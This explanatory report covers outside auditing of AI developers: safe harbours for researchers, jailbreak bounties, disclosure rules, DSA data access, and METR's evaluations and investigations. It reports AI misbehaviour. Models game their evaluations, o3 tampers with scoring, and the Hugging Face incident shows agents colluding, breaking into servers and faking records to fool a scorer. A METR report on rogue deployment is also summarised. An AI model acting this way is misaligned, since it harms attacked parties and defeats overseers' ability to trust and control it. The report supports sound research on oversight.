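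Protection depends on what researchers do rather than who they are. They may have to justify their conduct afterwards, so it matters who judges it. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher had acted in good faith. Longpre and colleagues think the most important condition of a legal safe harbour is that the developer does not have this power. They are right, because the researchers who most need protection are those whose findings embarrass the company.

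In the technical half, the developer makes reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, and restores any that it suspends by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to do this:

- Universities, public bodies or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them traceable keys to the API. Each organisation would answer for any misuse of its keys. The University of Michigan has played a similar role for research on Meta's social media data.
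- The developer could instead leave its ordinary enforcement in place and run an appeals process with published criteria, reasons for each decision and, ideally, independent reviewers.

Advance approval would prevent interruptions, but Longpre and colleagues concede that a developer might accept only a few friendly partners. Journalists and campaign groups might also struggle to find an organisation willing to vouch for them. Appeals are open to everyone but come too late for a study that depends on timing.

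One objection is that criminals would claim to be researchers. Longpre and colleagues answer that a malicious user gains nothing from the legal protection, because it applies only to people who followed the rules. This works well for most faults, but less well when the output itself is dangerous, such as usable instructions for growing a pathogen, because penalising the user afterwards doesn't take the instructions back. A developer could reasonably require advance approval for those tests and still protect everyone who studies discrimination, health advice or the safety of teenagers.

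### What developers offer now

More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists. The leading companies had promised at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report faults.

OpenAI acted first, extending its legal safe harbour to research on model safety after reading a draft of the proposal. In a July 2024 version of its policy, OpenAI promises this protection even for research into jailbreaks (techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards). Researchers must use only their own accounts, stop if they come across other people's data, and keep the details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release. Longpre and colleagues thought it was still unclear which activities the promise covered.

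Anthropic makes a narrower promise. Under the May 2026 rules of its security programme, it will not take legal action against people who look for flaws in its infrastructure and code in good faith, which it judges "in our sole determination". The programme does not cover jailbreaks, harmful content or false statements by the model. Anthropic invites people to email it about these problems, but that invitation does not include a promise of legal protection for the work of finding them.

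In January, HackerOne (2026) introduced the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a standard text that any company can adopt. It is close to the legal half of the proposal. It covers good-faith testing for any "flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome", waives conflicting terms of service, and rules out legal action even when a researcher gets round technical protections. It does not protect people who withhold findings until they are paid or who copy a system to build a competitor. The protection applies only to research that the tester reports to the company, on systems that the company owns or controls. In May, the HackerOne record for Anthropic's programme did not show that the company had adopted the statement.

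The technical half has made much less progress. A company that adopts HackerOne's text could hardly justify a ban by citing terms it has waived, but neither that text nor Anthropic's rules explicitly promise to keep accounts open or restore them. The closest equivalent is Anthropic's jailbreak programme, which gives accepted participants a free test version of its latest model after they sign a non-disclosure agreement.

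### Reporting a fault

The software industry has an established routine for reporting security flaws. The person who finds a flaw tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the problem, and then publishes. AI developers have copied much of this routine, but it is poorly suited to faults in a model's behaviour.

A researcher who finds a flaw first writes a report. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025, the report should give the flaw's type, severity and location, technical details, the steps to reproduce it, and evidence such as scripts or screenshots. It should also cover the possible impact, any recommended fix and any plans to publish. Each report should describe only one flaw.

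A report on a chatbot's behaviour also needs the model version, the date, whether the tester used the app or the API, what the account revealed about the user, and how many attempts were made and how many failed. For the invented homework chatbot, a useful report would state that 4 of 1,000 answers broke the rule and that only three of those four questions produced a violation when asked again. With only a single screenshot, the company could not tell a rare accident from a common fault.

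The finder then has to choose where to send the report. Anthropic takes security flaws through its bounty programme and most jailbreaks by email, and has a separate form for techniques that reliably extract information about biological threats. OpenAI has one programme for security flaws, another for certain safety risks, and a form for feedback on the model's behaviour. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a security report within three business days, but the policy containing that promise excludes the red-teaming of models.

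A prompt that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others, so many faults affect several companies. Software security has bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center, which can pass one report to every affected company, and a public numbering system so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. Anthropic asks the finder to send a separate report to each company. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks and other faults in model behaviour from its policy on assigning those public numbers. A researcher who finds that one prompt works on five chatbots may have to write five reports and follow five sets of rules, with no shared reference for checking whether all five companies have fixed it.

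The last step is publication. In its 2024 policy, OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days of receiving a report. Anthropic says it supports the right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. However, its rules forbid disclosure until the researcher has written confirmation from the company, and they set no deadline. A researcher who publishes without permission may lose the safe harbour. OpenAI allows itself more freedom when it finds flaws in other companies' software. It may publish if the other company seems unlikely to act, or if disclosure is essential to protect the public interest.

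Keeping a fault secret for a while makes sense for a jailbreak, which others could copy before the developer fixes it, but much less sense for a chatbot that tells people with a worsening asthma attack to wait a day. No attacker can exploit that fault, and patients who hear about it may ignore the advice. Ninety days is also a long time for a product that changes every few weeks. By the time a researcher is allowed to publish, the company can truthfully reply that the finding describes an old version.

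### Bounties and what they leave out

A bug bounty is a payment for reporting a fault. Developers offer bounties for ordinary security flaws, but they are more selective about faults specific to AI.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public programme for safety risks in March. It pays for reports of attacks such as those in which text on a web page takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it leak private data. General jailbreaks do not qualify, but OpenAI periodically runs private programmes for particular dangers, such as its *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* in 2025. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* also concentrates on biological threats and requires people to apply. Google's programme began in October 2025 and excludes jailbreaks, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. The table compares the four programmes, using SecurityWeek's figure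 for the top reward in OpenAI's safety programme.

| Programme | What it pays for | Top reward |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, safety | Hijacked agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, ways round account controls | $7,500 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5 biology (2025) | One prompt that gets answers to all ten test questions on biological and chemical dangers | $25,000 |
| Anthropic, model safety | New jailbreaks that work across many questions and reveal detailed information on biological threats | $35,000 |
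| Google, AI | Security flaws and abuse risks in AI products, excluding jailbreaks, hijacking through hidden text, and alignment problems | $20,000 |

OpenAI said in its 2024 policy that safety problems are not separate bugs it can fix directly and that they often need substantial research. That is a fair reason not to pay for each one. A company can't repair a tendency to flatter users the way it repairs a faulty login page, and paying for every report would bring in thousands of near-identical claims. But the policy also means that bounties attract little work on the faults that earlier audits found in ChatGPT, such as poor medical advice and missing referrals to crisis services. OpenAI's safety programme may consider a fault outside its list if it leads directly to harm and has a clear, separate fix, but faults like these seldom have one.

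The rules can also exclude rare but serious faults. Under OpenAI's rules, an attack that hijacks an agent through outside text qualifies only if it works at least half the time. One that worked once in 100 attempts would not qualify, though an attacker who tried it on 100,000 agents could expect to hijack about 1,000.

The private programmes pay the most but give researchers the least freedom to publish. OpenAI's GPT-5 programme placed every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement, and its successor for GPT-5.6 also requires participants to sign one. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. These programmes help developers repair their safeguards but don't inform the public, so a researcher who wants to publish an independent audit should think carefully before joining one.

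### The records only the developer holds

Testing can show that a chatbot gives a bad answer to a certain question, but not how many people ask that question. Developers could use their records to find this out, along with several related facts.

- Conversation logs show what users ask, what the chatbot replies, and whether a fault appears in real use.
- Usage records include dates, account settings and the actions of safety features. The dispute over ChatGPT's alerts to parents turned on such details, because records of when the accounts finished linking and when each alert went out could have settled it.
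- Training data can reveal the source of a bias, or whether a model had already seen the questions in a test.

Privacy is an obstacle to sharing the logs. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, sex lives and relatives, and a long conversation can identify someone even without a name. European data protection law gives extra protection to information about health and sexuality. To share it, a company generally needs the user's explicit consent or another specific legal ground, such as research with suitable safeguards. Usage records are easier to share, because a table of how many alerts went out each day doesn't have to contain anyone's words. Training data raises problems of copyright and trade secrets as well as privacy, and Longpre and colleagues note that developers often do not disclose it.

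Users can also donate their own chats. European law entitles people to a copy of their personal data, so in principle a researcher can collect conversations from volunteers without asking the developer. The volunteers should know who will read the chats, for what purpose, and how to withdraw. Their consent doesn't cover the friends or colleagues they told the chatbot about. Facebook raised much the same objection to the Ad Observatory. Researchers can reduce the problem by removing passages about other people before anyone reads the rest.

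Developers have published their own summaries more readily than the records behind them. Davidson and colleagues quote OpenAI's estimate, based on de-identified conversations, that more than 230 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week. The estimate does not show how often the answers are wrong. OpenAI also reported that doctors had found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable responses from a new model in sensitive conversations. Davidson and colleagues object that OpenAI did not publish enough about the testing for outsiders to examine the claim.

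### Article 40 and ChatGPT

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal route to some of this information. Article 40 applies to very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It was long uncertain whether a chatbot could count as either. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot to come under these rules, according to *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply.

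Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that Article 40 creates two kinds of access. Paragraph 4 lets vetted researchers request data, including non-public data, to study systemic risks or to judge whether the company's measures against them are adequate. These risks include harm to minors, to mental and physical health, and to elections. Paragraph 12 lets unvetted researchers, including those at nonprofits, obtain data that is publicly accessible on the service's interface.

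In July 2025 the Commission adopted rules that set out the procedure for vetted access. Researchers apply through an online portal to a national regulator. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and explain why the project needs it. If the regulator approves, it sends the company a formal request. The company can ask for changes if it doesn't have the data or if sharing it would endanger security or trade secrets. The researchers have to publish their results free of charge. Unlike any safe harbour, this procedure lets a regulator rather than the developer decide whether a project qualifies for the data.

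The second route is probably less useful for a chatbot than for a social network. Posts on X or Reddit are mostly public, but a ChatGPT conversation is normally visible only to the user and OpenAI.

It is also uncertain how much of ChatGPT the first route covers. The Commission based its decision on the search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, but many conversations involve no web search. Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. They add that even if the chat function is excluded, the company's duty to assess risks would give outsiders some view of how the model's design and training affect its answers. They also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social networking and not its messaging, a precedent OpenAI could cite for a narrow reading.

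AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that studies automated systems, is using vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI-written search summaries take readers away from news sites. A similar request about the sources ChatGPT cites would clearly concern its search function. It is less clear whether the law would cover a request for the records of alerts to parents. Article 40 allows researchers to study harm to minors, but OpenAI could reply that the alerts belong to the chat service, not the search engine.

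## Testing before release under contract

An invited evaluator can examine a model before its public release, and doesn't need a safe harbour because a contract authorises the tests. In exchange, the evaluator works to the developer's timetable and usually lets the developer read the findings before publication. METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a useful example because METR described these terms alongside its results.

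### From the agreement to the system card

The developer and the outside testers first agree on a scope. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes three kinds of work. In an independent evaluation, outsiders apply their own methods to a question such as how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. In a methodology review, they examine the developer's tests instead of repeating them, which suits experiments too large for most outsiders to run. In expert probing, specialists try the model on problems from their field and fill in a survey. For GPT-5, experts invented biological scenarios and judged how much a helpful-only version would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves.

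The evaluator then signs a non-disclosure agreement. In contract excerpts that OpenAI published, confidential information includes unreleased models, their outputs, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the agreement. The evaluator may use the work for non-commercial research but needs OpenAI's written approval to publish it. Under another excerpt, most confidentiality duties end after two years, except those covering trade secrets. According to the Future of Life Institute, evaluators can publish without OpenAI's approval if they run their tests independently on the released model. A fault found before release can therefore become public this way if the released model still has it.

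OpenAI offers to pay every assessor, though some decline, and says that no payment depends on the result.

The developer next gives the evaluator credentials for its API. A model can change until shortly before release, so evaluators often receive early checkpoints first and later the release candidate, which is the version the developer intends to publish. Sometimes they report only on an early checkpoint. METR (2026) published its summary on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but the observations dated from 23 September and concerned an early snapshot.

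Developers differ in who writes the public account of the tests. For Anthropic's models, METR drafts a summary, Anthropic can edit it, and METR approves the final text for the system card. OpenAI either writes its own summary and asks the evaluator to check the facts, or prints an excerpt that both sides accept. It has the final say over what goes into the card, though evaluators may publish longer reports after a review. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind did not name the outside testers, and its own staff rated the severity of the outputs and wrote the reports. A sentence about "external testing" in a system card may therefore be in the evaluator's words or entirely in the developer's.

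### The evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR access to the final checkpoint and to a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual safeguards. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought. It also received a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and updated answers to a questionnaire about risks from the company's models.

METR set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The test suite, which METR (2026) had enlarged in January, contains 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person at least eight hours. For example, a person takes about 45 minutes to train a simple classifier and about four hours to train a robust image model, according to The Decoder.

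METR runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve that relates its success rate to the time a person needs. In simplified form, the curve is

*p*(*t*) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the horizon and *b* determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the success rate is one half. With a horizon of 8 hours and *b* = 1, a model would complete 89% of one-hour tasks and 11% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not the time the model spends on them.

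This method requires a clear record of successes and failures, which METR did not get. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests used for scoring. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated such attempts.

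| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks |

An invented example shows why the figures differ so much. Suppose a model completes 13 of the 31 long tasks honestly, fails 8 and cheats on 10. Its success rate on long tasks is 42% if cheating counts as failure, 62% if the evaluator excludes the tasks it cheated on, and 74% if cheating counts as success. Only the first rate is below 50%, so the fitted horizon is below the typical length of the long tasks under the first method and above it under the other two. There are few longer tasks, so the data do little to limit how high the estimate can go. The upper limit of 11,400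 hours in METR's second estimate is more than five years of full-time work.

None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure can underestimate a model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success can overestimate that ability, because copying a hidden answer doesn't demonstrate the skill being tested. Leaving the attempts out would be fair if cheating were unrelated to difficulty, but a model may well cheat most on the tasks it cannot solve. METR added that the prompts and the wording of the tasks can also affect how often a model cheats.

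METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. It also judged that the model did not reach the "Critical" level for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities.

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the report. METR had an informal understanding that the teams would check only for confidential material, and it says it changed none of its conclusions in response. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on information that had since become public, but OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. That right could have covered METR's main finding if the OpenAI benchmark scores that METR used in place of a usable horizon were still private. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust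 formal oversight".

### From o3 to Claude Opus 5.5

METR's test of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini in April 2025 was simpler. It lasted 15 days and used earlier checkpoints of the models, and OpenAI supplied some internal results and helped interpret them. METR estimated a time horizon of about 90 minutes for o3 and 75 minutes for o4-mini. It found that o3 tried to cheat in roughly 1% of its task attempts, but much more often on some tasks. When asked to speed up a calculation on a graphics chip, o3 tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs, for instance by replacing the timer. METR scored successful cheating as zero and could still report a figure.

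METR saw no sign in o3's outputs that the model was deliberately hiding its abilities, but warned that outputs might not reveal this. In August 2025, METR used an AI model to review GPT-5's chain of thought. It also asked OpenAI to complete an "assurance checklist", a set of questions about whether anything in GPT-5's development could make the results misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025).

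By mid-2026, finding hard enough tasks had become a problem. METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not find an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but wanted more time, tests and information before giving a confident answer.

Later evaluations drew more heavily on the developer's own evidence. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, which included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR used its own tests as a supplement. Relying on the developer is reasonable when a model can solve most of the available tasks, and staff can describe failures that a short test would miss. It also makes the evaluation less independent,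 because an outsider cannot repeat 212 benchmarks in ten days.

The evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, had similar limits. METR (2026) had API access for 10 business days, half the minimum that Charnock and colleagues propose, and used five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR did not assess the model's alignment or try to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies.

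Anthropic wrote in the model's *System Card* (2026) that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI, and that external testing was "consistent with this determination". METR and Frontier Design were among the outside evaluators, so the statement may not refer only to METR's work. It claims little about METR's evaluation, because a test can be consistent with a company's determination without having checked it.

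### Reviewing the developer's own argument

An outsider can check the developer's reasoning instead of testing the model. Anthropic has invited METR to do this for its risk reports, in which it argues how much danger its models pose. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rates the risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contribute to a catastrophe as "very low, but not fully negligible". It came out in October 2025 with an internal review and one by METR.

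Anthropic showed METR the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from earlier alignment tests and the evidence behind a decision about one of its safety thresholds. METR then asked follow-up questions in writing and in calls, including whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. For each major claim, METR judged whether Anthropic had supplied enough information and whether the reasoning was sound, and decided whether it agreed. It also commented on the proposed redactions.

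METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Claude Opus 4 might pursue harmful aims without spelling them out in its chain of thought, so Anthropic's tests could miss them. METR thought this unlikely, partly because the model's abilities were limited.

The review of Anthropic's February 2026 report was more critical. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, based mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so even if everyone had chosen it, the survey could not have distinguished a 1% risk from a 49% risk.

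Five employees initially gave a higher answer in Anthropic's survey. Anthropic contacted them and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) records that one of the five had never directly said so. METR also objected that Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, and that the survey's title and wording might have encouraged low answers. More broadly, METR argued that ruling out full automation did not rule out the danger, because AI could speed up progress enormously by doing all the coding, experiments and analysis while people still chose the direction of research.

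METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it called the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate. It based its conclusion instead on its own evaluations and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated any dangerous field of research. The criticism makes the review more useful than simple agreement would have been, because a weak survey could give false reassurance about a later model that has no record of public use.

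This form of audit can also be slow. For this review, METR received the extra documents on 6 March, sent its objections on 25 March and submitted a draft on 14 April. The review appeared in May, three months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Anthropic could veto publication but made no redactions. METR also produced a second version that allowed for corrections it expected from Anthropic, but it advises readers to use the original (METR, 2026).

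METR reviewed two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 report with different levels of access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they describe as relatively lightweight. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also had extensive non-public data. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but judged that those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

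### The Frontier Risk Report

Testing one model before its release gives the public little information about the models a company uses only internally. In May 2026, METR published a pilot study of the risk from such models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study covered 16 February to 16 March and was not tied to any product launch.

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chains of thought. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could include. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

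METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one that would be hard to stop. METR expected a hard-to-stop deployment to become substantially easier to make within months.

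The companies had less control over this publication than over METR's earlier reports, but they kept some important powers. Any company could withdraw without public notice until it approved the use of its non-public information, so one that disliked its private report could have left without readers knowing it had taken part. METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies had affected some decisions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies.

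METR stands by the conclusions, which are unflattering to the four participants. The omissions matter more to a customer or regulator who wants to know which company has the weakest controls, but the report was not designed to answer that question.

### Government testers

Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI also have agreements with developers to test models before release. For GPT-5, both examined cyber, biological and chemical dangers and tested OpenAI's safeguards.

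Private evaluators sometimes get similar access. The nonprofit FAR.AI also tested GPT-5's safeguards, and several private groups have used versions without filters. But governments have had some advantages. OpenAI gave the British institute an early version of the safeguards for o3 and o4-mini, and later showed it internal designs for GPT-5.5. Transformer reported that Anthropic made an exception for the institute when it restricted its Mythos model to American organisations. Governments can also employ people with security clearances, who may recognise a dangerous answer about a weapon that a private tester would miss. Developers still give access voluntarily, and Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1 before release.

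Governments publish only part of what they learn. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* charts models' success rates by release date. It divides cyber tasks into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert, and separately tracks skills such as a simplified form of self-replication. Such charts show how quickly models' abilities are growing, but not whether the safeguards on a particular product work.

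The institute has also published results for individual models, including its finding that GPT-5.5 could complete a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that it estimated would take an expert 20 hours. By contrast, in the section on outside assessments in the o3 and o4-mini system card, OpenAI gives results from METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs, but lists only the subjects that the two governments tested. Keeping the details of an attack secret makes sense, but withholding whether the safeguards passed or failed is harder to justify.

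### What outside results have changed

The clearest documented case of such testing affecting a safeguard is GPT-5.5. In six hours of expert red-teaming, the British institute found a universal jailbreak, a technique that got past the model's protections against cyber misuse on many different harmful requests. OpenAI evidently changed the safeguards in response, but the institute could not verify the fix, so outsiders do not know how well it worked.

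Before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models, OpenAI retrained copies to find out how dangerous they could become if a malicious user did the same. It asked outside assessors to examine the method over several weeks. OpenAI changed the final retraining process in response, recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. The changes probably improved its estimate of the danger, but they are not evidence that the models became safer.

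METR's reviews have changed what Anthropic wrote. An earlier draft of the 2025 review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems with the sabotage report, and the final version listed 9 and 3. Anthropic corrected slightly more problems than this drop suggests, because some of the remaining ones were new. At METR's suggestion, Anthropic also disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in effective computing power used to train Opus 4.

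None of these accounts describes a delayed or cancelled release. That may be partly because METR judged the catastrophic risk to be low in most of the cases above, which gave the developers little reason to stop. Secrecy may also be a reason, since a company that postpones a model after a bad result has no obvious incentive to say why, and the evaluator may be unable to. To know how often outside findings change a decision, researchers would need to see the failures as well as the published successes. OpenAI's record of adopted and rejected recommendations for gpt-oss is a good example of what to publish, and developers could do the same for other evaluations without revealing how to carry out an attack.

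## Evaluators inside the company and investigations after incidents

An evaluator who tests a finished model learns how that version behaves, but not what its training rewarded or what earlier versions did on the company's computers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, often long before release. A model with aims its developer did not intend might start a rogue deployment or try to corrupt its successor. The danger also depends on company procedures that prompting the model can't reveal, such as whether monitoring covers every use of a model and how staff respond to a warning.

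Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to make before it continues to build more advanced models. The claims concern subversion, which means a model's attempts to undermine the methods that align and control it or its successors.

- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency towards it.
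- The model never attempted it during internal use.
- The developer would detect reasoning that led to it.

Only the second claim is mainly about testing a model. To check the first, an auditor needs the training tasks, the rules for scoring them and records of how the model earned its rewards. Checking the third requires logs of internal use, and checking the fourth requires access to the company's monitoring systems. An embedded evaluator, who works in the developer's offices and on its systems but is employed elsewhere, can in principle see all of these.

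### How embedded evaluators work

The work is more like inspecting records than trying to break a chatbot. To find out whether a company's tests would catch a model that deceives users, for example, evaluators read the tests, transcripts of past runs and the company's written safety argument. They search the transcripts for deception, usually with the help of an AI model because there are too many to read, and check the passages it flags. They may also run their own tests on an earlier checkpoint. If a file is missing or a figure looks odd, they can ask the person who produced it.

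Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one such project. OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. OpenAI provides workspace, computers and computing power, but Transluce takes no payment. The team can ask for more access, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce can take disagreements to OpenAI's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

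Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. When a report finds no problem, the record should help readers see whether the evaluators examined the relevant files or never received them.

Evaluators have also tested companies' safeguards this way. METR staff spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and later three weeks testing OpenAI's. They found weaknesses in both.

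### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents that it had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, and broke into its servers.

OpenAI asked METR and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of free model time. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on 26 August.

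OpenAI set the review period, 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions. The table gives METR's answers, which METR calls preliminary.

| Question | METR's answer | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Which models took part? | About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol | A small share may have run on other models |
| What were their instructions? | To exploit a given program through one specified flaw and no other | The agents may also have treated messages from other agents as instructions |
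| What happened, and in what order? | The main message board began on 8 July and the attack on 11 July, and most agents stopped on 12 July | METR had to reconstruct the times of individual actions |
| What was the agents' reasoning? | They recognised that the attack was outside their task, but thought it would help the group cheat on the test | AI tools selected most of the passages that METR read |
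| Did they conceal their actions? | Yes, at least 96 transcripts contain faked records of commands | Subtler fakes may have escaped notice |
| Did they collaborate? | Yes, through more than 70,000 messages and files | It is hard to tell how much of this helped them |
| Did the test itself contribute? | Yes, because many of its tasks were impossible and pushed agents to look for ways to cheat | How training shaped the behaviour was out of scope |

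The most surprising finding is that the agents carried out the attack to learn about and defeat a check that OpenAI had never built. Within hours of starting the message board, they had worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, and they could have achieved a perfect score by submitting them. But they believed that the scoring system would also read their transcripts and reject a code obtained the wrong way. Much of what else they did after that was also an effort to understand and get around this check.

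In every case METR saw, agents that wrote about altering their transcripts were likewise trying to fool the automated scorer, not people. The clearest attempts to mislead humans targeted Hugging Face and other victims. For example, one agent wrote a harmless-looking description for a malicious change to Hugging Face's code.

OpenAI requested the seventh question, about the role of the test. The question was worth asking because the test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the specified flaw. But a badly designed test better explains why the agents would cheat than why they would attack another company. Whether they would attack depends more on training, which METR could not examine.

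### How the investigators got their evidence

OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The researchers began on the evening of 29 July with about 80 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and raw chain of thought, and about 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI supplied another 200 transcripts and the full set of 1.2 million board entries, which arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, the researchers wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

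On a second visit in early August, the researchers tested how complete their evidence was. They randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and tried to find the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could trace only three of those. With so few messages about the attack, the true share that could be traced could have been anywhere from about 4% to 48%. OpenAI then repeated the analysis on about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

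OpenAI responded by inviting the researchers back on 15 August and giving them 1,196 transcripts, which brought the total to about 1,300 after accounting for overlaps. A new sample indicated that these agents had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages on the board. Because parts of many transcripts were missing, METR estimated that it had covered a little over 90% of the agents' board activity.

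This check is the best evidence that the investigators did more than read files chosen by OpenAI. They showed that the first selection was inadequate, and the company filled most of the gap. However, the check started from messages on one board, and some agents also communicated elsewhere. METR relied partly on OpenAI's estimate that this was a small share. By 20 July, when the board was copied, agents had enough control of the system hosting it that they could have edited or deleted messages, although METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much.

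The investigators could not query the internal model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted that model and that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems directly. They had to request datasets, and relied on conversations with nine OpenAI researchers to understand how staff had compiled the data.

### How confident METR was

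Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. Even if each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, one person would need more than 30 years of full-time reading to get through 1,300 of them. The researchers therefore gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of reports.

One of those agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents also tended to summarize events from the viewpoint of the agent under investigation. For instance, the summary of the malicious change to Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR expects that other errors remain.

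GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found no case in which the model lied in its analysis, but could not rule this out and was not confident it would have noticed. Using a different model would have removed this conflict of interest, though that model might have had other weaknesses. The researchers spot-checked what they could, and said the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

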